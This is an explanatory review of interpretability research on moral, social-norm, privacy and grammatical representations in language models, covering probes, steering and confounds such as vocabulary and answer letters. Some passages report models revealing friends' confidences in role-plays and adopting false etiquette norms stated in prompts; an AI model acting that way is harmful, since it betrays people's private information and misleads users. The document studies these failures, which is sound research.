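The moral probes' high accuracy is uncertain partly because the test was small. Each probe was tested on 16 sentences, and one with a true accuracy of 79% could plausibly get all 16 right. Taking the best result from 16 layers also raises the measured accuracy. A larger problem is that moral and neutral sentences, or virtuous and vicious ones, usually differ in vocabulary, topic and sentiment (how positive or negative the wording is), so a probe could be detecting those differences instead.

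*The Straight and Narrow* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of sentences that begin the same way and end in either a virtue or a vice. In one pair, a speaker at an animal shelter shows either "compassion by volunteering to help" or "apathy by ignoring the needs of the animals". The two endings are about equally long and have the same structure. But the paper builds each pair around a word from a dictionary of moral terms, putting virtue words in the virtuous endings and vice words in the vicious ones. A classifier could therefore separate the endings by counting words like "compassion" and "help" on one side and "apathy" and "ignoring" on the other, without representing the acts at all.

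The sentences "The guard lied to the thief to protect the child" and "The guard lied to the child to protect the thief" contain the same words, but most people would excuse the first lie and condemn the second. Counting words or adding up how pleasant they are can't distinguish the two sentences. A probe that gets such pairs right has to use information about who lied to whom, and for whose sake.

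Grammatical minimal pairs come close to this standard without special effort. "The guest thanks the host" and "The guest thank the host" have the same topic and tone. A good set of agreement examples also includes "The guests thank the host", where "thank" is correct, so the word alone doesn't indicate an error.

Grammar probes also score very high when the contrast is easy, as Wang and colleagues' probes did on damaged sentences. To interpret the moral results, Reblitz-Richardson trained six more probes on equally small sets of matched pairs, for sentiment, formality, tense, grammatical number, topic and grammaticality. All six reached 100% at their best layer. So moral probes have no advantage over grammar probes when both are tested the same way.

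The moral probes' accuracy at an early layer also suggests that they rely heavily on vocabulary. At the first layer of the 1B model, they classified 94% to 100% of the test sentences correctly. The first layer does little to combine words into a representation of who did what to whom, so most of what a probe detects there probably comes from the individual words.

Probe accuracy tends to fall when the wording changes. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) used ETHICS, a benchmark with separate sets of questions about duty (deontology), consequences (utilitarianism), virtue, justice and commonsense morality. In Llama-3.3-70B, probe accuracy ranged from 84% on utilitarianism to 95% on virtue. When Xu and colleagues rephrased the test scenarios without changing their meaning, the probes' new predictions correlated only weakly with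 the original ones. They concluded that the probes partly depend on the benchmark's wording.

Yu and colleagues tested their directions on more varied text, Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. They measured how well each direction separated posts about its foundation from a non-moral baseline. At the layer where separation was greatest, the median AUC across the seven base models ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority among the five foundations, where 0.5 is chance. Wang and colleagues' grammar probe, which was also tested on unfamiliar material, reached 0.76 on BLiMP in a model of similar size. The comparison is rough, since people disagree more about the moral content of a Reddit post than about a BLiMP error. Still, the apparent advantage of moral probes disappears when the test sentences don't resemble the training sentences.

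### Controls for sentiment

None of these studies fully separates moral content from emotional content. Yu and colleagues partly checked this by scoring their scenarios with VADER, a tool that adds up the positive and negative words in a text and gives a score between −1 and 1. The breaches of convention averaged +0.01. Loyalty (+0.21) and fairness (+0.04) scenarios were more positive than that on average, while sanctity (−0.03), care (−0.07) and authority (−0.19) scenarios were more negative. The five moral directions therefore can't all be a single direction for unpleasantness.

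But sentiment could still contribute to each moral direction. Authority, which had the most negative scenarios, gave the best results on Reddit, and loyalty, which had the most positive, gave the worst. One would expect this pattern if the directions partly track sentiment and moral posts on Reddit are mostly complaints, but with only five foundations it could easily be a coincidence. To help settle the question, one could remove a sentiment direction from each moral direction, as Li and Kim removed plausibility and other properties from grammaticality.

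Reblitz-Richardson suggests, but did not run, another control that would use sentences that are emotional without being moral, matched with neutral ones in the same way. "The host's dog died during dinner" is sad, but nobody did anything wrong. If a direction computed from such sentences resembled the six moral directions, the similarity among the six would come from emotional charge.

### Several directions with a common part

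Researchers usually measure how similar two directions are by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(θ, φ) = (θ·φ) / (|θ| |φ|)

Here |θ| is the length of θ. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For (4, 2) and (2, 4), the dot product is 16 and both lengths are √20, so the cosine is 16/20 = 0.8. A model's activations have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are almost always nearly at right angles. With 2,048 dimensions, their cosine is typically within a few hundredths of zero.

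The model seems to represent the six moral foundations with separate directions that have a small part in common. Reblitz-Richardson found that the cosines between the foundation probes averaged 0.26 at a middle layer of the 1B model, and every pair was positive. The cosines would be close to 1 if the model had a single moral direction, and close to 0 if it represented each foundation independently. The cosines between directions for the six non-moral properties averaged only 0.013, so unrelated properties do not share such a part.

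The choice of neutral sentences strongly affects these numbers. Suppose that a researcher computes six directions by subtracting the same average, n, from six different averages:

θ₁ = m₁ − n, θ₂ = m₂ − n, and so on

Every direction now contains −n, so the directions will resemble one another even if the six properties are unrelated. In Reblitz-Richardson's test with non-moral properties, the average cosine between directions rose to 0.53 when all the properties shared one pool of neutral sentences. The figure of 0.26 for the moral foundations is not inflated in this way, because each foundation has its own matched neutral sentences.

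Two studies agree to some extent on which foundations are close together. In Reblitz-Richardson's 1B model, loyalty and authority were the most similar, at 0.33, and care and authority the least, at 0.19. Yu and colleagues computed a direction from each pair of foundations and measured how far apart the Reddit posts about the two lie along it, in units of the spread within each group. Loyalty and authority were hard to separate in all 14 models, with distances from 0.06 to 0.27. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the models, as in Reblitz-Richardson's. Sanctity was usually farther from the other foundations. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, its distance from authority was 0.82.

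Moral foundations theory predicts a different grouping, with care close to fairness, and loyalty, authority and sanctity together. Neither study found this grouping, although Reblitz-Richardson's statistical test was too weak to detect it reliably, because six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways. Yu and colleagues present their results as support for the view that morality has several irreducible parts. The results are evidence against a single moral direction, but they are poor evidence for the theory's particular list of five foundations, because the model barely separates loyalty from authority.

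The care direction may also depend on the dataset used to compute it. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions in the 7B model from 30 of the psychologists' original scenarios, five for each foundation. The care direction from these scenarios had a cosine of 0.19 with the care direction from the matched pairs. For the other foundations, the cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. Within the matched pairs, directions for *different* foundations had an average cosine of 0.41 when computed by the same method, though at a different layer. On average, then, directions for different foundations in the matched pairs were more alike than directions for the same foundation across the two datasets. Averaging only five scenarios per foundation adds noise, which lowers the cosines between datasets, but differences in vocabulary and style probably lower them too.

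### Transfer compared with grammar

Li and Kim found that a probe trained on one kind of grammatical error often works on another, which they take as evidence that grammaticality has a general direction. Xu and colleagues ran the closest moral counterpart to this experiment. They trained a probe on each of the five sets in ETHICS and tested it on the other four, in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Transfer was uneven. In Llama-3.3-70B, the deontology probe classified 67% of the virtue questions correctly, but the commonsense probe classified only 51% of the justice questions correctly, which is about what guessing would achieve. The probes' predictions had high confidence even where transfer failed.

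Xu and colleagues take the unevenness as evidence against a single dimension running from good to bad. But the five sets also involve different kinds of judgment. The deontology set includes questions about whether an excuse justifies neglecting a duty, the utilitarianism set is about which of two scenarios is better, and the virtue set is about whether a trait describes a character. The label "yes" can therefore mean that an excuse is reasonable in one set and that a person is cowardly in another. Probes might transfer badly between these sets even if the model had a general sense of right and wrong. BLiMP doesn't have this problem, because the task in every set is to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair.

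Some probes transfer poorly only because the cut-off between the two classes doesn't fit the new text. Reblitz-Richardson tested the foundation probes on 300 short dilemmas, such as one about a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The probes classified poorly, with an accuracy of 61.3% in the 1B model and 54.0% in the 7B model. But each dilemma scored higher than its matched neutral sentence over 90% of the time. The change from single statements to stories had shifted all the scores up or down together. String probability likewise separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better in matched pairs than with a single cut-off.

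The foundation directions also capture little of a dilemma that sets two foundations against each other. For example, the direction for dilemmas between care and authority lay mostly outside the plane spanned by the care and authority directions. On average, the directions for the two conflicting foundations accounted for about 12% of a dilemma direction's squared length, compared with 4% for two foundations that the dilemma did not involve. The other 88% may represent the conflict itself, as Reblitz-Richardson suggests, but some of it probably reflects the dilemmas' storytelling style.

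A moral experiment as strict as Li and Kim's would keep the question fixed and vary only the kind of wrongdoing. Researchers would train a probe to separate acceptable from unacceptable acts using only examples about theft, then test it on betrayal, cruelty and disobedience. Each example would pair an acceptable act with an unacceptable one described in the same words. Existing studies come close to parts of this design, but none combines all of it.

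### Separating the verdict from the reasoning

A probe for moral verdicts could also pick up the kind of reasoning a question invites instead of the verdict, because questions that mention rules may more often have "unacceptable" as the answer. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) controls for this by balancing the two factors. Half of the questions appeal to a rule ("Given the social rule that...") and half ask about "the outcomes and effects on those involved". Within each half, the correct answer is "acceptable" as often as "unacceptable", which gives four groups of 180 training examples each. The scenarios come from ETHICS and two other moral benchmarks.

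Shi trained one probe for style and one for verdict in the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Scores along the style direction correlated with the style of the question at 0.88 to 0.98, and with the verdict at 0.03 at most. Scores along the verdict direction correlated with the verdict at 0.86 to 0.91. The two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated.

This rules out a single scale of strictness, which could not track both factors so closely. But the near-zero correlation is less surprising than it looks, because style and verdict are independent in the design. A score that closely follows one can't correlate strongly with the other.

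How far the style direction goes beyond wording is uncertain. Shi compared the probe with classifiers that use only the words of the question, first on benchmark questions and then on 32 questions with new phrasings:

| Classifier for style | Benchmark questions | New phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written list of keywords | 87.9% | 75.0% |
| Single-word counts | 100% | 50.0% |
| Word-pair counts | 100% | 43.8% |
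| Probe on activations | 100% | 59.4% |

On the benchmark, counting words worked as well as probing the activations. On the new phrasings, the probe did better than counting words but worse than a list of keywords. It got 19 of the 32 questions right, a score that random guessing would equal or beat about one time in five. Shi also left each of the four sources of questions out of training in turn. The probe scored at least 90% on three of the omitted sources but 51.7% on the fourth, where both styles of question begin with the same words. The design doesn't balance the styles within each source, so the probe may partly be detecting where a question came from.

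Shi reports no such comparison for the verdict probe, which matters more for moral acceptability. The probe classified all 240 benchmark test questions correctly, while the Qwen model answered only 61.3% of them correctly. Since the probe was right even where the model was wrong, it can't simply have been detecting the answer the model was about to give. Either the activations represent the correct verdict and the model fails to use it, or the probe relies on clues in the questions' wording.

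Two directions that are almost independent when read can still affect the same answers when added to steer the model. Shi measured the change in the log odds of answers like "acceptable" and "yes" against answers like "unacceptable" and "no". On questions with a rule and a permissive answer, adding the style direction raised the log odds by 2.0, which multiplies the odds by more than seven, while adding the verdict direction raised them by only 1.1. The style direction also changed the answers in the other three groups. At a lower strength, it had more than twice the effect of two random directions. Ablating either direction had almost no selective effect, perhaps because the model encodes the information in several places.

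All of Shi's questions specify which considerations the model should use. In a further test with neutral prompts, scores along the style direction had no detectable correlation with the kind of reasoning the model used. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) studied this spontaneous reasoning more directly in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*. They asked models to reason in four steps and had another model estimate how much each step drew on each of five ethical theories. The dominant theory changed in 55% to 58% of the transitions between steps. Their probes predicted the mixture of theories 17% to 22% better than a baseline given only the step number. Models may therefore represent the kind of moral reasoning they are using, but the signal is modest.

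### English and Chinese

Hu, Zeng and colleagues trained probes on virtue and vice sentences in each of two languages, using a Llama-3.1 model. At the best layer, a single probe classified sentences into ten classes (a virtue and a vice for each of five moral foundations) with 65.6% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. They then trained separate probes for each class in one language and tested them in the other.

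Probes often transferred much better in one direction than the other. For care, probes trained on Chinese did about 28 percentage points better on English than English probes did on Chinese. For sanctity as a virtue, English probes transferred better, by about 30 points. Transfer was good in both directions for vices of sanctity, such as defilement, and poor in both for vices of fairness. Hu, Zeng and colleagues attribute the differences to culture. They suggest, for instance, that the Chinese representation of care includes the Confucian idea of benevolence, which is broader than avoiding harm.

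A simpler explanation also fits the data, because the sentences in each language come from that language's own moral dictionary, and the Chinese dictionary is not a translation of the English one. A probe trained on a more varied set of care words would transfer better however the model represents benevolence. Using translations of the same sentences in both languages would separate the two explanations. This is easier for morality than for grammar, because translation preserves the act a sentence describes, such as a robbery, but not its grammatical errors.

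### Steering moral directions

Most moral directions change a model's answers when added to its activations. Yu and colleagues added each foundation direction while the model filled in a moral questionnaire designed for people, with ratings from 1 to 5. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the ratings for that foundation rose steadily as they added more of its direction and fell as they subtracted it. In the four models where they could compare methods, adding ten related sparse-autoencoder features worked at least as well as adding the foundation direction in 17 of 20 cases. The foundation directions also shifted the models' answers about their political views and general values, mostly in ways that psychologists would predict from human data. The models kept their general knowledge as long as the added vector was no more than a fifth as large as the typical activation.

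Base models responded too, so chat training didn't create these directions, though it did change how much effect they have. In the Qwen models, the base version was two to four times as responsive as the chat version, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B the chat version was more responsive. Reblitz-Richardson's results from early in training also suggest that the directions form while a model is learning to predict text. The average cosine between foundations rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, and probe accuracy rose from chance to 97%.

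Hu, Zeng and colleagues steered the model while it continued short stories, using a vector equal to the average for virtuous sentences minus the average for vicious ones. GPT-5 judged over 85% of the continuations virtuous with strong positive steering and fewer than 20% with strong negative steering. In a story about an injured bird, the model originally called the bird a bad sign, but when steered it wrote that a girl gently picked the bird up. Steering therefore changes what the model writes, but this doesn't show that the vector is specifically moral, because a vector for pleasant language might also produce kinder stories.

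Xu and colleagues found that steering along their probes' directions did not make the models more accurate on ethical questions, and they concluded that the directions have no causal link to moral reasoning. That conclusion may be too strong, because adding the same vector to every question pushes all the answers the same way. Even a direction that did represent acceptability would make a model more lenient or more severe without making it better at telling right from wrong. A stronger reason to doubt the probes is that steering also changed whether the models tended to choose the option labelled A or the one labelled B, which suggests that the probes had partly learned the position of the answer.

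## How language models represent social appropriateness

Whether an act is socially appropriate depends on where it happens and who does it. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of drinking coffee, which people expect of a customer in a café but not of a barista who is busy serving or a child in a classroom. An act can also be acceptable in each of two circumstances but not when they combine. Drinking soda is usually fine for someone who is working, and usually fine for a waiter, but a waiter who drinks soda while working breaks a norm.

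This limits what a linear probe can do. Suppose that a model's activations represented the act and the person's role only separately, so that a probe could only add a score for one to a score for the other. On a ship, the chef should cook and the engineer shouldn't, so "chef" would need a higher score than "engineer". But the engineer should repair the engine and the chef shouldn't, so "engineer" would also need a higher score than "chef", which is impossible. A linear probe can get all four cases right only if the model has already combined the act with the role by the layer that the probe reads.

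Grammar also depends on combinations, since "thank" is correct after "guests" and wrong after "guest". But one agreement rule covers nearly every noun and verb in English, while nobody could list all the rules for who may do what and where. In another respect, social norms are closer to grammar than to morality. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) list arbitrariness and change over time among the key features of human norms, and grammar has both. They propose that people follow norms by completing familiar patterns, much as a language model does.

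### Two collections of norms

NormBank contains 155,000 norms. To collect them, Ziems and colleagues gave annotators in the United States a setting and a behaviour, and asked when people would find the behaviour expected, okay or unexpected. Spitting at a dentist's office, for example, is unexpected if the person spitting is the dentist or a patient who is still checking in. Later work calls these labels "expected", "normal" and "taboo".

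The definitions of these labels mix what people ought to do with what they usually do. "Unexpected" covers acts that are forbidden or stigmatised, but also acts that people merely think very unlikely, such as wearing a top hat to the dentist. A probe trained on NormBank could therefore track how common an act is, just as a grammar probe could track string probability. The labels are also noisy. A majority of outside raters judged only about half of the annotations fully correct. Some disagreements came from differences in knowledge. One annotator, probably familiar with a Cambodian New Year tradition, marked honouring one's ancestors as normal on that day, while another marked it as unexpected.

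*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." Crowd workers wrote them in response to 104,000 situations, many of which came from Reddit and an advice column. Workers then rated the rules and the acts they describe on 12 dimensions, including how good or bad an act is, whether it is legal and how much cultural pressure people feel about it. The collection includes both social and moral norms. For punching a friend who stole from the narrator, one rule is against injuring people and another allows wanting revenge. Forbes and colleagues found that some acts are morally neutral but under strong cultural pressure, while others are morally charged but left to the individual. A probe trained on the labels "bad" and "good" would mix social norms with moral ones. The rules reflect only English-speaking cultures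 in North America.

### What researchers have looked for inside models

Judging by their answers, language models know everyday norms well, at least American ones. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that the models predict these norms more accurately than most individual people. Models are less reliable about how norms differ between societies, according to *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026).

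There is much less evidence from activations about social appropriateness than about grammar or morality. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) observes that probing research has concentrated on syntax, word forms and meaning, with much less work on cultural and social properties. Nobody seems to have repeated Li and Kim's transfer experiment with social norms, for example by training a probe on table manners and testing it on dress codes or queueing. The existing studies mostly use chat models, while the main grammar studies use base models. Wang, Qiu and colleagues left chat models out of their grammar study because chat training changes a model's next-word predictions in ways that would confuse the analysis. Any difference between the results for grammar and for social norms might therefore come from the kind of model used.

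### Privacy norms

The most direct attempt to find a social norm in a model's activations concerns privacy. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) start from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its context. Those norms depend on whom the information is about, who shares it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared (in confidence, for instance). For example, a doctor may discuss a patient's depression with a consulting specialist to plan treatment, but not with friends at a dinner party.

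Wang, Xiong and Shu wrote 500 matched pairs of this kind and ended each text with the words "From a privacy standpoint, this practice is". They read the activations at the last token in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In every model, a logistic probe at the best layer separated appropriate from inappropriate flows perfectly, with an AUC of 1. As with the moral probes, this score is weak evidence, because phrases like "dinner party" and "casual conversation" reveal the label. The better evidence is that a probe trained only on the matched pairs reached an AUC of 0.84 on scenarios from an existing privacy benchmark.

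Wang, Xiong and Shu also looked for a privacy direction with principal component analysis. On the benchmark, the first component scored 0.43, which is worse than chance, and the first three together scored 0.77. They conclude that a single direction cannot capture privacy norms. But their logistic probe also uses a single direction, and it did better than the three components. The first component's low score may instead come from how they found it. They describe subtracting the activations for each inappropriate flow from those for its appropriate partner, then centring the differences before looking for the direction of greatest variation. If two pairs give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), their mean, (2, 0), is the direction one would want. Centring subtracts that mean and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the analysis finds a direction at right angles to the one wanted.

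One study varied the kind of information, the recipient and the terms on which the information is shared, one at a time, to find separate directions for each. In one set of texts, a specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist asks a coworker about Jordan's chronic illness. A classifier could tell these five recipients apart almost perfectly using the part of the activations that varied with the recipient. Using only the part that varied with the kind of information or the terms, it did about as well as guessing. This shows that the models represent who receives the information separately from what the information is. They could do this without representing norms separately, because telling a journalist from an employer doesn't require judging what either should hear.

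### Where the probe and the answers diverge

The same models often revealed secrets. In one test scenario, the model plays Cameron, whose friend Alex has told him in confidence about an eating disorder. At a team lunch, a colleague asks whether Alex is all right. Llama-3.1-8B disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-plays, half of which called for keeping a secret and half for sharing information. The four models did so in 24% to 39% of 270 benchmark scenarios about confidences.

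Wang, Xiong and Shu call this a "privacy awareness gap" and attribute it to the model failing to act on a norm it encodes. However, the texts they probed explicitly asked for a judgment about privacy, while the conversations in which they counted disclosures did not. The activations may represent the norm only when the prompt raises the question of privacy. Probing the model during conversations in which it reveals a secret would settle this. The instruction to answer "as Cameron would" also complicates the result, since some people in Cameron's position would gossip.

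They then steered the models by adding all three directions at once:

x → x + α(v_information + v_recipient + v_terms)

With α = 1, disclosures by Llama-3.1-8B in the role-plays fell from 42.5% to 0.5%. (The paper also gives 5%, but only 0.5% fits the 98.8% reduction it reports.) A single privacy direction from the logistic probe reduced them only to 21.5%. On the benchmark, with α = 0.5, the single direction raised disclosures from 24.1% to 47.4%, while the three directions together lowered them to 2.6%. Each of the three alone raised them above 50%. In Llama-2-7B, one of the other models, the combination raised disclosures on the benchmark from 23.7% to 43.3% at α = 1.

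The steering that produced these reductions also damaged the model's answers to 200 ordinary requests that had nothing to do with privacy. On a scale from 1 to 5, their helpfulness fell from 4.58 to 1.04 at α = 0.5. At α = 1, helpfulness, coherence and relevance all fell to 1, the lowest possible score. This makes the reductions less impressive, because a model that can't write coherent answers will reveal little private information. The automated judge rated 90% of the steered role-play answers as appropriate, but its instructions said that the right behaviour was not to reveal the information, so it may have accepted incoherent answers because they revealed nothing. The comparison with the single direction is also uneven, because three directions of length 1 at right angles add up to a vector of length √3, or about 1.7, which made the combined steering considerably stronger at the same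 α.

### Etiquette, politeness and register

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) studied etiquette across 75 countries. In one of their 9,261 scenarios, a guest hands a wrapped present to the host of a birthday party. According to the guide the researchers used, a host in Indonesia should put it aside and open it later. Given only the country, three models with 8 to 27 billion parameters chose the locally correct one of two options in 76% to 87% of scenarios. When the models answered in their own words, their advice matched the local norm in only 58% to 75%.

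The models usually followed a false norm when the prompt stated one, such as that Indonesians open presents at once. Llama-3.1-8B kept to the correct norm in only 25.5% of the scenarios it had answered correctly when given the country alone. When Arif and colleagues blocked the connections that carry information from the false statement to later tokens, the figure rose to 88.9%. The model still had the information it needed, but the false statement overrode it. All three models resisted the false norm in fewer than 8% of scenarios when the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, but in 43% to 91% when the user expressed doubt about it.

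Arif and colleagues also isolated the part of the activations that separates true from false norms only when the prompt names the country. This part comes close to measuring whether conduct fits a place, because the same statement about presents can be true of one country and false of another. It distinguished true norms from false ones with an AUC of 0.85 in Qwen, but only 0.69 in Llama and 0.67 in Gemma, so the signal is weak in two of the three models.

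Other work on manners addresses appropriateness less directly. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) used a benchmark of cultural etiquette to identify individual units. Switching off the units identified only with this benchmark had little effect on any other cultural test. These units may be specialised for etiquette or for the benchmark's style of question. Research on politeness mostly measures how polite prompts change a model's answers. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes one study that examined a model's internals, but the model dates from 2019 and has only 82 million parameters.

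Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, examined register, the style of language that suits an occasion. They rewrote requests for emails and job applications to include more hedges ("maybe", "I think") and tag questions ("isn't it?"), and found that the replies became plainer and less formal. A small Llama model encodes such features in its early layers, where they are entangled with other features. However, a probe for hedges detects the style of a text, not whether that style suits the occasion. Their result on politeness is more relevant to appropriateness. The politeness of the replies did not change, even though the rewritten requests were many times more polite. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models fit their politeness to the kind of document they are writing.

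### Steering a norm or steering a letter

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a direction represents appropriateness if adding it to a model's activations makes the model more likely to call an act appropriate. The tests use NormBank and four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The researchers paired descriptions that share an act and a setting but have different labels. For example, cooking on a boat is expected if the person is a chef and taboo if the person is an engineer. Each description was followed by a multiple-choice question with the options A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and then "Answer:". The researchers read the activations at the last token and subtracted the average for the taboo cases from the average for the expected ones. They did the same for the other two pairs of labels.

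The model has processed the options when it reaches "Answer:", so it may already assign more probability to C for the chef and to A for the engineer. The resulting direction could therefore encode the difference between expected and taboo, the difference between being about to write C and being about to write A, or both. The two explanations predict the same answers with this lettering.

Gao and colleagues separated them by keeping the direction fixed and changing what the letters stand for. Suppose that A now means expected, B means taboo and C means normal. The invented numbers below show how steering from taboo towards expected might change the log probability of each letter:

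| Letter | New meaning | If the direction carries the meaning | If the direction carries the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | expected | +2 | −1 |
| B | taboo | −1 | 0 |
| C | normal | 0 | +2 |

The effect on the intended meaning is the change for A, which now means "expected", minus the change for B, which now means "taboo". This is 2 − (−1) = 3 if the direction encodes the meaning, and −1 − 0 = −1 if it encodes the letter. The effect on the old letters is the change for C minus the change for A, as in the original lettering. This is 0 − 2 = −2 if the direction encodes the meaning, and 2 − (−1) = 3 if it encodes the letter. If the direction encodes the letter, steering towards "expected" therefore makes the model favour "normal" and lowers "expected" relative to "taboo".

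The real results looked much more like the second case. The table gives averages over the four models and the three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random directions of the same length:

| What A, B and C stand for | Effect on the old letters | Effect on the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
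| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

An effect of 4.63 multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 100. Anyone who tested only the original lettering would think steering controlled the norm very well, but in two of the five reassignments of the letters, it moved the answers away from the intended meaning.

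The directions do seem to encode some of the meaning. If steering had only raised one old letter and lowered the other by the same amount, the average effect on the meaning would have been about −1.5 in the first two reassignments and zero in the other three. All five measured values are higher, though one only barely. Much of this difference may come from Qwen2.5-7B. A larger test also changed the letters to X, Y and Z or to numbers, and shuffled the order of the options. In Qwen, the effect of steering followed the meaning more than the letters. In the other three models, it followed the letters, or their counterparts in the new sets. In all four, the effect depended more on the letter than on the line where it appeared.

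Gao and colleagues also located the letter effect within the direction. They found the 4 to 16 dimensions in each model along which small changes to the activations most affect the choice between the letters. They split the direction into the part that lies in those dimensions and the rest. The first part had only 15.4% of the direction's squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect. The rest kept 1.0% of the effect, and steering with it alone did not make the model follow the meaning any better. So most of a steering direction can be irrelevant to the result researchers measure.

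Social Chemistry 101 gave the opposite result. Its labels are bad, ok and good, and in all five reassignments steering moved the answers towards the intended meaning more than towards the old letters. One possible reason is that its pairs compare different acts instead of the same act in different circumstances. A general direction from bad to good would be enough to tell helping a neighbour from running a blender at 5am, but not to tell an act by a chef from the same act by an engineer. The choice of layer may also explain part of the difference. Gao and colleagues steered three of the four models at a layer nearer the middle for Social Chemistry 101 than for NormBank. On NormBank, steering affected the meaning more than the letters halfway through the models, and the reverse was true three quarters of the way through.

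Steering can thus raise a model's score on a multiple-choice norm test with little or no change in how the model treats the norm. Without steering, the models chose the right NormBank label only 47% to 51% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. As with Xu and colleagues' ethical directions, adding the same vector in every case did not help the models tell which of two circumstances made an act more appropriate.

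### Which moral steering results this affects

Gao and colleagues mention several studies that steer models' moral profiles, values or cultural leanings, including Tlaie (2024) and Sauter and Schirmer (2026). They did not retest those studies, so we don't know whether the same problem affects them. That depends on how each study computed its direction and measured the result.

Shi's verdict direction is among the more open to the objection that it only makes the model favour certain answer words, because Shi measured its effect on the odds of particular words, such as "acceptable" and "yes". The direction probably contains more than a leaning towards those words, since the verdict probe was often right where the model was wrong. But that leaning could still be the part that changes the answers, just as a small part of the NormBank direction produced nearly all of the letter effect. Xu and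 colleagues saw a related problem, a shift between options A and B.

Yu and colleagues derived their foundation directions from scenarios without answer options, so the directions are less likely to reflect a preference for a particular answer. But the questionnaire asked for numerical ratings, so steering may have raised the numbers without raising moral concern. Reversing the scale would test this. The stories that Hu, Zeng and colleagues steered had no answer options, so a preference for a letter or number cannot explain why they became kinder.

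## Whether moral and grammatical value are kept apart

People call both sentences and acts "good". A language model might therefore represent a well-formed sentence and a kind act in partly the same way, and grammaticality might then distort how it represents morality, or the reverse. *Value Entanglement*, by Seong Hah Cho, Junyi Li and Anna Leshinskaya, looks for this distortion by measuring moral and grammatical value in the same sentences, and it seems to be the only study that has done so.

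### Seventeen acts in four versions

The researchers wrote first-person sentences about 17 acts, of which seven are good, three neutral and seven bad. Each sentence has four versions, with no grammatical errors, one error, two or three errors, and four or more. That makes 68 sentences in which morality and grammaticality vary independently. One group of native English speakers rated how moral the acts were, and another group rated the grammar, both on a scale from −10 to 10. Four of the sentences show the design:

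| Sentence | Grammar rating | Moral rating |
|---|---|---|
| I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life. | 8.88 | 9.05 |
| I donating my kidney save a stranger's life. | −3.71 | 9.53 |
| I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult. | 8.22 | −9.57 |
| I abandon my children at rest stop because they being difficult. | −3.78 | −9.57 |

People judged morality and grammar almost independently. Their moral and grammatical ratings correlated at 0.05 across the 68 sentences. Error-free sentences averaged 8.6 for grammar when they described good acts and 8.4 when they described bad acts.

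Some of the sentences are flawed. "I sell counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients" is labeled as having one error but has none, and people rated its grammar 8.56. Errors can also make the act unclear. The moral rating for testifying against corruption fell from 5.35 to 2.09 once the sentence had four or more errors. To check how much meaning the errors destroyed, the researchers had models correct the sentences and Claude Opus 4.8 compare the corrections with the originals. The corrections nearly always kept the same people and actions. They often differed in detail when there were many errors, but no more for bad acts than for good ones, so lost meaning can't easily explain a link between morality and grammar ratings.

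### Moral content shifts grammar ratings

The researchers then asked language models for the same two ratings. For grammar, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to the error-free sentence about abandoning children and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement money on clean water, quoted with the error "retirement saving". The error may be a misprint, but people gave the correct version a grammar rating of 8.22, the same as the sentence about the children.

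Qwen2.5 7B's correlation of 0.48 between moral and grammatical ratings (0.46 in an earlier analysis) was the highest of any model with publicly available weights. The figure for Gemma 3 27B was 0.40. The table compares several models' grammar ratings with people's ratings of grammar and of morality:

| Model | Correlation with people's grammar ratings | Correlation with people's moral ratings |
|---|---|---|
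| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

Eleven models with publicly available weights showed a significant effect, and none of the recent closed models did. But GPT-3.5, an old closed model, had the largest effect, and the open models Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS had almost none, so whether a model is open doesn't fully explain the difference. Size doesn't explain it either, since Qwen2.5 72B still had a correlation of 0.37 with people's moral ratings.

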